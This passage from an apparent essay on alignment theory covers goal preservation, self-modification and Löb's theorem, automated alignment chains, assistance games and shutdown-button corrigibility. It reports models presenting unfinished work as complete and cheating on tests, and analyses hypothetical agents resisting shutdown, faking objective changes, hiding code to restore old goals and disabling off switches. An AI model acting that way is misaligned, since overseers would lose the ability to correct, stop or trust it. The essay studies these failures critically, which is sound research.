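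Current models are a long way from that limit. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave it a different name, which a maximiser with one fixed goal would have no reason to do. A Redwood Research essay describes other behaviour that fits no single goal. Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped before finishing a large task and presented the work as complete, but when the researcher asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. A system that maximised task completion would have carried on, and one that maximised the appearance of success would have kept up the pretence. The essay attributes most of this behaviour to "a kludge of motivations" that had worked well in training. Anthropic has proposed a theory of why training tends to create human-like AIs, and people aren't consistent maximisers either.

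This weakens any argument that a system will drive everything else to an extreme just because its training objective was slightly wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to a system that keeps going until its proxy can rise no further, not to a model that gives up early. But a system isn't safe just because it isn't a maximiser. Redwood Research's essay predicts that the drive to appear successful will eventually be catastrophic if nobody corrects it, since more capable models could learn to pursue apparent success over longer periods and to tamper with whatever people use to check on them. The essay also gives a 70% chance that the particular behaviour it describes will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but predicts that similar problems will persist where even experts find the work hard to judge.

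The fixed-objective scheme was appealing because designers who specified U correctly could leave the rest to the system. If training instead produces a bundle of habits, the system isn't maximising U, so a correct U doesn't guarantee that it will behave as intended.

Designers could reintroduce a maximiser by building one around the model. A program might generate a thousand plans with a language model, rate them with a second model, and carry out the highest-rated one. This makes any given plan at most a thousand times as likely as it would be if the program used the first suggestion, so a one-in-a-million disaster has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in each run. With a billion plans, this limit is too loose to be useful. Barnett's idea of connecting a model's judgements to "a generic function maximizer" is the extreme version. It would give the objective a definite place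 in the system, and errors in those judgements would then matter as much as the errors of any other proxy.

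## Whether the objective would survive self-improvement

Suppose the designers have managed to build a system that pursues the objective they specified. If it is better at AI research than people are, it will be able to rewrite its own program or design a successor, and the objective has to survive every such change. For that, the system needs a reason to keep its objective and the knowledge of how to pass it on. It probably has the reason, but it is much more doubtful that it has the knowledge.

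### Why a maximiser would keep its objective

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A system has to judge a proposed change to its objective by its present objective, because it has no other standard until it makes the change.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate this with a machine that maximises paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Suppose thumbtacks are cheaper to make, so the choice looks like this (the numbers are invented):

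| Choice | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the objective | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to thumbtacks | 10 | 5,000,000 |

The machine judges the switch only by the paperclip column, where switching yields 999,990 fewer paperclips. The thumbtack column favours switching, but the machine would use that column only after it had switched. An agent would reject smaller changes for the same reason. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

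Designers who got the objective right would want the system to preserve it, but the same reasoning gives a system with the wrong objective a motive to resist correction.

### Three ways to value a change of objective

Whether a real program would reason like this depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies a model in which every action determines both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will use from the next step on. The agent can therefore change its utility function at any step. No real system has that much freedom, so the model is a severe test of whether an objective would survive.

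In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with "return 1", which gives every situation the top score. Suppose the reward averages 0.6 a step while the agent plays properly, and would average 0.05 once it no longer cared about chess. Suppose also that each step counts 90% as much as the one before, so that a steady score of u adds up to 10u. Ignoring the step it takes to type the command, three kinds of agent would value the options as follows:

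| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | How it expects to act after the command | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | As it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | As the modified agent would | 6 | 0.5 |

A hedonistic agent would replace its utility function with "return 1", which Everitt and colleagues proved is always optimal for such an agent. Afterwards it may care only about surviving and keeping anyone from restoring the old function, which could make it hard to stop.

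The ignorant agent doesn't understand that changing itself will change what it does. It expects to play chess equally well whether or not it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to modification and may wreck itself by accident. Designers who think of an agent as separate from its environment tend to build this kind.

The realistic agent foresees that its modified self would play badly, and it judges that outcome by the utility function it has now, u₁:

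value of an action = E[u₁(next step) + γ × (value, by u₁, of what the modified agent will then do)]

where γ is the discount rate, 0.9 in the example. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. An agent choosing its next policy could always keep the present one. A policy that would do worse after even one observation the agent considers possible would lower the total it is maximising, so it doesn't choose that policy. The same reasoning applies at the next step, and at every step after that.

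Hibbard proved a weaker version in 2011, assuming that an agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains from the change. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent does well by its own utility function almost by definition. The two failures are more useful results because they show that goal preservation depends on a particular design. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it. And it doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to send higher rewards, which would be wireheading and would leave the utility function unchanged.

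Realistic agents, which judge future outcomes by their present values, also pose a problem for designers who want a system to go on learning its objective. Suppose the system values a cup of tea at 1 and a cup of coffee at 0, and expects people to teach it the reverse. By its present values, the coffee it would make after learning is worth nothing, so it would do better to turn itself into a system that doesn't learn. Designers can avoid this by making the learning procedure itself the objective, as Dewey did, but the system then has a reason to protect the procedure, including any mistakes in it.

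#### The claim that a superintelligence would set its own utility to infinity

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that any superintelligence people design will end up inert. His toy example is a program that slides eight numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. It scores 100 − n for a solution that takes n steps, and −n for any unsolved position. The shortest solution takes two steps and scores 98. If the program can also rewrite its utility function to return infinity, doing so scores higher than any sequence of moves, so the program rewrites the function and stops. Menezes argues that people could not prevent this by protecting the function, because a superintelligence would by definition find a way past any protection they devised.

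The comparison uses two different utility functions, one for the 98 and another for the infinity. A realistic agent uses its present function for both. Rewriting the function takes a step and leaves the tiles out of order, so it is worth −1 at best, and the agent solves the puzzle instead. Such an agent has no reason to try to get past the protection, even if it could.

Menezes's argument does apply to hedonistic agents, although they may fight to survive instead of becoming inert. Miller and colleagues would say that a machine that prefers a high reading on its own meter was never maximising paperclips, and its designers were mistaken about its goal. Designers could easily make that mistake because, according to Everitt and colleagues, systems built to optimise their reward at every step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to modify themselves.

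### When a maximiser would change its objective

Even a realistic agent will change its objective if the change serves its present objective. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a paperclip maximiser is captured by a more powerful AI devoted to preserving ecosystems. The captor reads the maximiser's goal from its source code and orders it to adopt the captor's goal instead. It threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser obeys because that will result in more paperclips.

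Häggström notes that this works under both classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer theory meant partly to make agents immune to blackmail. An agent known never to give in to threats may receive fewer of them.

Promises can have the same effect. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which Alice can be nice or mean to a machine. Suppose her being nice is worth 10 to the machine, and the machine promises her a reward that would reduce its payoff by 3. Once she has been nice, the machine gets 7 if it keeps the promise and 10 if it breaks it, so a maximiser breaks it. Alice foresees this and is mean, and the machine gets 0. If the machine had first changed its objective to include a penalty of 5 for breaking its word, breaking the promise would leave it with 5, so it would keep the promise. Alice would then be nice, and the machine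 would get 7 by its old objective instead of 0.

This works only if Alice can see the penalty and believes the machine won't remove it later. Miller and colleagues point out that a machine that can rewrite itself is harder to trust, because it can always repair a ruined reputation by changing its objective again.

They think a system far more powerful than everyone else would have no use for such bargains, so in the single-system scheme the danger, or opportunity, comes before the system is that powerful. In their story, a paperclip maximiser of about human ability fears that its programmers will switch it off, so it changes its objective to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. It keeps the new objective even when it could safely kill them. But the machine would have preferred to fake the change, or to hide code that would restore the old objective once it was safe. Programmers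 could rely on the bargain only if they could read the objective and rule out such hidden code, and nobody can reliably do that with a large neural network.

If there were thousands of competing superintelligences instead of one, Miller and colleagues expect that each would keep giving up parts of its original objective to gain an advantage over the others, until very little of the original was left.

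#### Objectives that mention themselves

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the utility function doesn't depend on whether the agent has been modified. If the paperclip machine's objective also included a bonus of two million for having a goal other than paperclips, switching to thumbtacks would score 2,000,010, while keeping the objective would score 1,000,000. No designer would add that bonus on purpose, but a learned objective might well include something about the system itself, such as being an agent its makers would approve of.

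An objective with conditions in it doesn't have to change when the machine learns which condition holds. A machine told to do one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false doesn't need a new objective when somebody proves the conjecture. At most, as Miller and colleagues note, it might save memory by deleting the half that no longer applies.

#### Philosophical reflection

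Müller and Cannon object that a superintelligence would be better than people at ethics, as at everything else, and would therefore see that some goals are not worth having. They consider a machine built to win at Go, and ask why it could work out that killing everyone would help it win, but not that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström answers that the machine can understand the second thought but has no reason to accept it. If the number of Go games it wins stays the same, killing everyone has zero utility by its own standard. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't judge its goal by some more fundamental standard. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would have had a different goal all along, such as making paperclips until it came across a worthier aim.

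That reply makes the argument true by definition, because any machine that gives up its goal is counted as having had a different one. It doesn't help designers find out which of the two kinds of machine they have built. Häggström also grants that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, leaves some of the questions unsettled.

Omohundro suggests that people revise their goals so often because they don't clearly know what those goals are. Today's trained models may be similar. A model with a jumble of motives has no single objective by which to judge a change. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and turn them into explicit utility functions. But a jumble of motives could become any of many different functions, and the system might begin to defend its objective only after settling on one that nobody specified.

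### How much of this survives Thorstad's critique

Goal preservation belongs to a family of claims called instrumental convergence, which hold that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means, such as power or survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk slide between three claims of increasing strength:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
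- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, even if power is useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI would sacrifice everything else to get it.

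Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most reward functions favour keeping options open and hence avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and settle in any of three others. If every ranking of the four states is equally likely, staying on is best three times out of four. Thorstad replaces shutdown with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states, in which the machine does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the other three remain, the best of the 100 states is in Dreamland 97% of the time. So either designers can easily pacify a machine by giving it a Dreamland, or we can learn little about what a machine will do by counting reward functions. Thorstad thinks training makes some goals far more likely than others, much as his upbringing made him unlikely to enjoy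 robbing people.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it doesn't show what a maximiser with that objective would do.

The paperclip calculation starts with one maximiser and one objective and doesn't count goals. Thorstad's paper, which is about power, doesn't dispute it. His distinctions do undermine the broader prediction that any advanced AI will fight to keep its values. A system that cares about many things could see that keeping its present values would serve them and still let people change them, because it also cares about people having a say. The fixed-objective scheme calls for a maximiser, though, so the calculation applies to it unless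 the objective gives weight to people's say. Systems other than ideal maximisers may also tend to keep their values, since researchers have seen a language model act to preserve its values during training.

### Trusting a smarter successor

A realistic agent keeps its objective because it foresees what each modification would do. That is easy when the modification is "return 1", but much harder when the successor will be smarter than the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that an agent can't check what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already know all the successor's best moves, and the successor wouldn't be smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent has to trust its successor on general grounds,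 without knowing which specific actions it will take.

People sometimes use formal proof when they need software to be extremely reliable, as in an autopilot. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what such a machine can prove.

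#### Why an agent that demands proof can't approve its equal

Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) takes this to mean that a proof system can't show that its own proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove the statement.

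Suppose an agent A₁ acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It plans to build a faster and smarter agent, A₂, that follows the same rule.

1. Building A₂ is an action, so A₁ has to prove in T that whatever A₂ does will be safe.
2. A₁ can't predict what A₂ will do. From A₂'s program it knows only that if A₂ takes some action b, then T proves "b is safe".
3. To get from there to the safety of b, A₁ needs T to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". It needs this for every b that it can't rule out in advance.
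4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves "b is safe" for every one of those actions, however reckless.
5. If T also proves that one of them is unsafe, T contradicts itself, and a system that contradicts itself can prove anything.

If T is sound, it can't prove what step 3 requires for any unsafe action, so A₁ can't approve A₂ on these grounds. It couldn't approve an exact copy of itself this way either.

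Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we add the axiom "φ is false" to T, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove φ. This is equivalent to proving its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

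*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) stresses how much step 3 requires. A₁ could easily check one of A₂'s proofs, but it has to endorse in advance every judgement A₂ might ever make.

#### Partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and offered some ways around it. The simplest is for each successor to use a slightly weaker formal system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom saying that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. But after a hundred generations the chain reaches an agent that uses T₀, which can't approve a successor that also uses T₀. Each agent accepts fewer proofs than the one before, though it may be faster.

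Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also replaced the countdown with an unspecified number κ. Each agent proves that its successor's conclusions hold with κ reduced by one. Since no agent learns the value of κ, they can all use the same system, and the chain of successors needn't end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought such technical methods only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

Agents can also trust their successors too readily. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* notes that the strongest ways of allowing this trust make an agent's reasoning inconsistent, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. It proves that its successor will make sure this happens, so it doesn't press the button itself. If every successor reasons the same way about the next, nobody ever presses it.

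Another approach is to keep the original agent as the checker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests forbidding the successor from acting and using it only to find proofs, or limiting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, similarly proposes that every self-modification should come with a proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the checker can stay simple while everything else improves. But somebody has to state formally what the proofs should establish, and while this can be done for "this program never writes outside its own memory", nobody knows how to do it for "this network pursues what people intended".

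Limited computing power doesn't remove the obstacle, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and speed. Changing the logic can help. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid this.

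Real systems mostly reason with probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein had been less hopeful, reporting that many of the same obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. Demski and colleagues say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance, and they sketch some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

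Demski and colleagues' easiest result is for an agent that chooses in advance how to act in every situation it might face. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the world responds only to what it does, not to how it thinks. (Häggström's ultimatum breaks this condition, because the other AI punishes the captive for having the wrong goal.) But they don't find the result satisfying, because an agent that has already decided everything doesn't need to trust anyone.

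An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it is 80% sure that its other press is red, then pressing red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green only 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red both times. It gets $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent has no such reason if it never fails to coordinate with itself in this way, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

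Abram Demski has since turned to a model closer to what happens in AI companies, according to a page about him by MATS, a research training programme. In this model, one idealised reasoner represents human scientific progress and another represents AI progress, and Demski asks when the first should trust the second.

A superintelligence could still improve itself by accepting a successor that would very probably keep its objective, as people do when they train a colleague. But small risks compound over many generations. If each successor has a 99% chance of keeping the objective, the objective has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. If each has a 99.99% chance, that rises to about 99%. The system therefore needs extremely reliable estimates of how likely each successor is to keep the objective.

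### Successors that have to be trained

If the successor is a neural network, the system has to train it, because it can't write its utility function into the network as a line of code. Training can produce a goal other than the one specified, whoever does the training, so even a system that badly wants to preserve its objective may not know how. It might refuse to build a successor, or improve itself only in ways it understands, such as running the same network on more computers.

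The self-improving systems built so far rely on tests instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code and build on the versions that score best on programming benchmarks. The paper reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. If the score is a poor guide even to how well an agent's later versions will program, it is unlikely to show whether they have kept an objective that the benchmark doesn't measure.

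AI developers have a related plan in which people share the work of checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as a chain. Agent N works with human researchers to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, meaning it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The plan assumes that the first agent isn't scheming and that each step up in ability is small enough for the current agent to manage.

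Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much of the work consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and that people judge with systematic errors. One such task is deciding what a good result on an honesty test implies about a far more capable system that nobody can safely test in a position of real power. If people reward the agents for research that looks convincing, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

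Even if every study is sound, it is easy to combine their results incorrectly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming, and that a scheming agent would pass each of ten studies half the time, while an honest one would always pass. The agent passes all ten.

| How the ten studies are related | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| Independent | About 1 in 4,100 |
| 10% chance that all ten share the same blind spot, otherwise independent | About 1 in 80 |
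| All ten certain to share the same blind spot | 1 in 9 |

If the ten studies share a blind spot, all ten clear a scheming agent together half the time. A reviewer who overlooked a one-in-ten chance of a shared blind spot would underestimate the danger by a factor of about fifty. A shared blind spot is quite likely when copies of the same model write all the studies, since the copies share their training and its biases. The model they are judging might also have learned from much of the same data.

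Human scientists make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues mention that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light waves. Later experiments corrected them, but deploying a scheming superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. AIs doing research may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues report that on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Those failures are fairly easy to catch, but mistakes in judging a whole body of research may be harder to catch.

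This argument is about what could go wrong and includes no estimate of how often it would. Anthropic's agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, which is some evidence that AI systems can do useful alignment research. But the report on that work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits its conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It cites a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that success with these failures may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

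Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. But to know whether it had, they would have to predict how training generalises or find a way to judge the harder tasks. They could also break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate it until the dispute comes down to a single point that a person can decide. Existing methods of this kind don't include a way to combine many uncertain and related answers, which is the step where the ten studies went wrong.

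They suggest testing such methods on questions whose answers experts already know, with non-experts as the judges. They also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check properly. Both would make it easier to catch mistakes in the first few assessments, while people can still follow the arguments. Later assessments may depend on concepts that no human reviewer understands, and each one must establish that the next agent can be trusted to help judge its own successor.

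## Whether an uncertain or correctable objective avoids the problem

People could live with many errors in an objective if the system let them fix each one as they found it. A maximiser that is sure of its objective has a reason to prevent those fixes, so Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about theirs. *Human Compatible* sets out three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do.

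### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a model that researchers now usually call an assistance game:

1. A person and a robot act in the same world, whose next state depends on what both of them do.
2. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior, which gives a probability to each possible θ.
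3. The same reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) scores both of them, where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions. The robot can't see the score.
4. The robot revises its beliefs about θ as it watches her, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward given those beliefs.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that learns a person wants coffee might adopt the goal of having coffee itself, whereas in an assistance game its goal is for her to have the coffee. She also has a reason to teach the robot her preferences. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two paperclips, as she would when working alone, the robot will infer a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot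 can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, for a total of 51.

#### Why the robot would let her switch it off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the model to shutdown. Let U be the value to the person of something the robot is thinking of doing. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks and she is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from asking is therefore

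E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60. Going ahead is worth −10 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. Asking a reliable person is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20, because she allows the action only if it is good. If she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, she allows the good action 60% of the time and the bad one 40%. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 60 = 0, no better than dropping the action.

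The robot tolerates fewer errors as it grows more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of going ahead | Value of asking a reliable person | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 20 | 40% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 14% |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |

In the first row, a robot that gives up on asking drops the action. In the other two rows, it goes ahead and disables the switch if it has to. Sometimes that is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might consider all humans as unfit to control it as the toddler is to control the car.

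Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. Private information can also lead even a well-aligned agent to resist shutdown, according to a result by Garber and colleagues cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025). If the robot knows something the person doesn't, it may expect her to veto a good action.

### What happens once the system has learned

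A system that learns quickly ends up in the last row of the table. *Problem of fully updated deference* bases an objection on this. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from Yudkowsky's institute to Russell's group at Berkeley. Suppose a system thinks that one of three objectives is the true one, and that people know which. With invented numbers, maximising the right objective scores 100, maximising a wrong one scores 0, and people left to themselves would achieve 60.

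| What the system does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Picks an objective at random and maximises it | 33 |
| Lets people shut it down and pursue their own aims | 60 |
| Stays on, watches people until it knows the answer, then maximises | Nearly 100 |

The last option gives the system a reason to avoid a shutdown it would otherwise cooperate with, even before it has learned anything, because it can foresee how useful the learning will be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their model. If the robot has another source of information, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

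Supporters of assistance games can say that if the system learns the right objective, nobody needs the off switch any more. The danger is that the right objective isn't among the three candidate objectives. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that is going to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would learn from what people say about colour, but their objections to the paperclips wouldn't change its plan.

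Making the system believe that it can never learn the right objective doesn't help. *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that if the system can learn nothing about that objective from people's behaviour, it has no reason to defer to them. It would average over the objectives it still considered possible and act as though the average were its objective.

#### Errors that learning doesn't fix

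*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a case in which a programmer gets one sign wrong. A risky action is worth 2 to people if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. A safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the system has the faulty reward function, which assigns the risky action a value of 54 when θ is 1.

The faulty system may learn θ perfectly from people's orders and still take the risky action. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2. The disaster happens in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, people would do better not to switch the system on. Carey shows that a hard-wired override raises the expected value to 0.9, but only until the system finds a way around the point where the override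 applies.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the system's beliefs about θ are correct. Carey concludes that a system could meet this assumption in practice only by being uncertain about everything that might matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. A shutdown button is supposed to work when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the design being correct.

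A bad prior can have the same effect without any bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. For the first shape, her next block has to go at the side. For the second, it can go at the side or on top. The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone, so it considers a block at the side only twice as likely if she wants the first shape as if she wants the second. If she wants the first shape but the robot starts out 75% sure of the second, her block at the side lowers that to 60%, and the robot finishes the wrong shape. Whenever it starts out more than two thirds sure of the second shape, she can't stop it from building that one.

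Their solution is a robot that expects her to choose blocks partly to communicate her goal. If she wanted the second shape, she would have shown it by putting the block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step in games where each goal has an action that reveals it. Assistance games are generally intractable to solve exactly, but approximate methods are improving. *The Oversight Game* reports that a system called AssistanceZero gave effective help in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. All of these methods require the true goal to be among the possible goals the system considers.

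#### A fixed objective one level up

In an assistance game, the robot chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_θ P(θ|h) E[R | a, θ]

where h is everything it has observed. People can affect h, but they can't change the prior or the rule that turns h into P(θ|h). By the definition used since the start, this is a fixed objective, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves say that the robot always has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human".

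As with Dewey's design for learning a utility function, the system has a reason to protect the prior and the rule, including any mistakes in them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to steer it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

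Giving a system a prior over objectives and having it learn from people's behavior makes some specification mistakes harmless. If the prior gives the true objective a probability of one in a million, and each observation is ten times as likely under that objective as under the alternatives, six observations bring it to about even odds. A system with a fixed, hand-written objective can't correct it this way. But if the prior gives the true objective a probability of zero, it stays at zero whatever people do. And if the system misreads people, more evidence can make it more confident in the wrong objective. I therefore consider Russell's proposal a better way to specify a fixed objective, with a larger margin for error, rather than a way to avoid having one.

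### Building in a willingness to be corrected

Soares and colleagues tried to get correction without relying on the system's uncertainty. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they study the simplest case, a shutdown button. The system's utility function should meet five demands:

1. The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
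3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds successors and subsystems only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it maximises its normal objective, U_N.

Suppose U_N assigns 100 to carrying on, and the designers add a second function, U_S, that assigns 20 to shutting down. The system then gains 80 by keeping people from pressing the shutdown button. If the designers raise the 20 to 150, the system gains 50 by getting someone to press the button, and it might do something alarming to make that happen.

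In 2010, Armstrong suggested making the system care equally about both cases. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from a scene in which a guard sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. A very intelligent AI would simply take control of the guard or the detonator, unless it didn't mind being blown up. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is its earlier action and

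f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

In the example f is 80, so both cases are worth 100. If a windfall raises the value of carrying on to 300, f rises to 280 and the two cases stay equal. The system shuts down when told to, and it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press.

#### Why indifference isn't enough

The system also won't give up any utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for a fleet of cranes, and making them obey the button would reduce its utility by 0.01. If the cranes ignored a shutdown, U_S might fall by 1,000, but f would rise by 1,000. The system therefore avoids the 0.01 loss and builds cranes that don't obey the button. Carey adds that it might even dismantle the button if the parts were slightly useful for something else.

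Indifference also encourages a kind of self-deception. Suppose U_N is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. Since the compensation now gives the system 10 after tails as well, it builds the arm. A system that couldn't reach its own button might arrange to do something destructive after every piece of bad news, so that people would press it.

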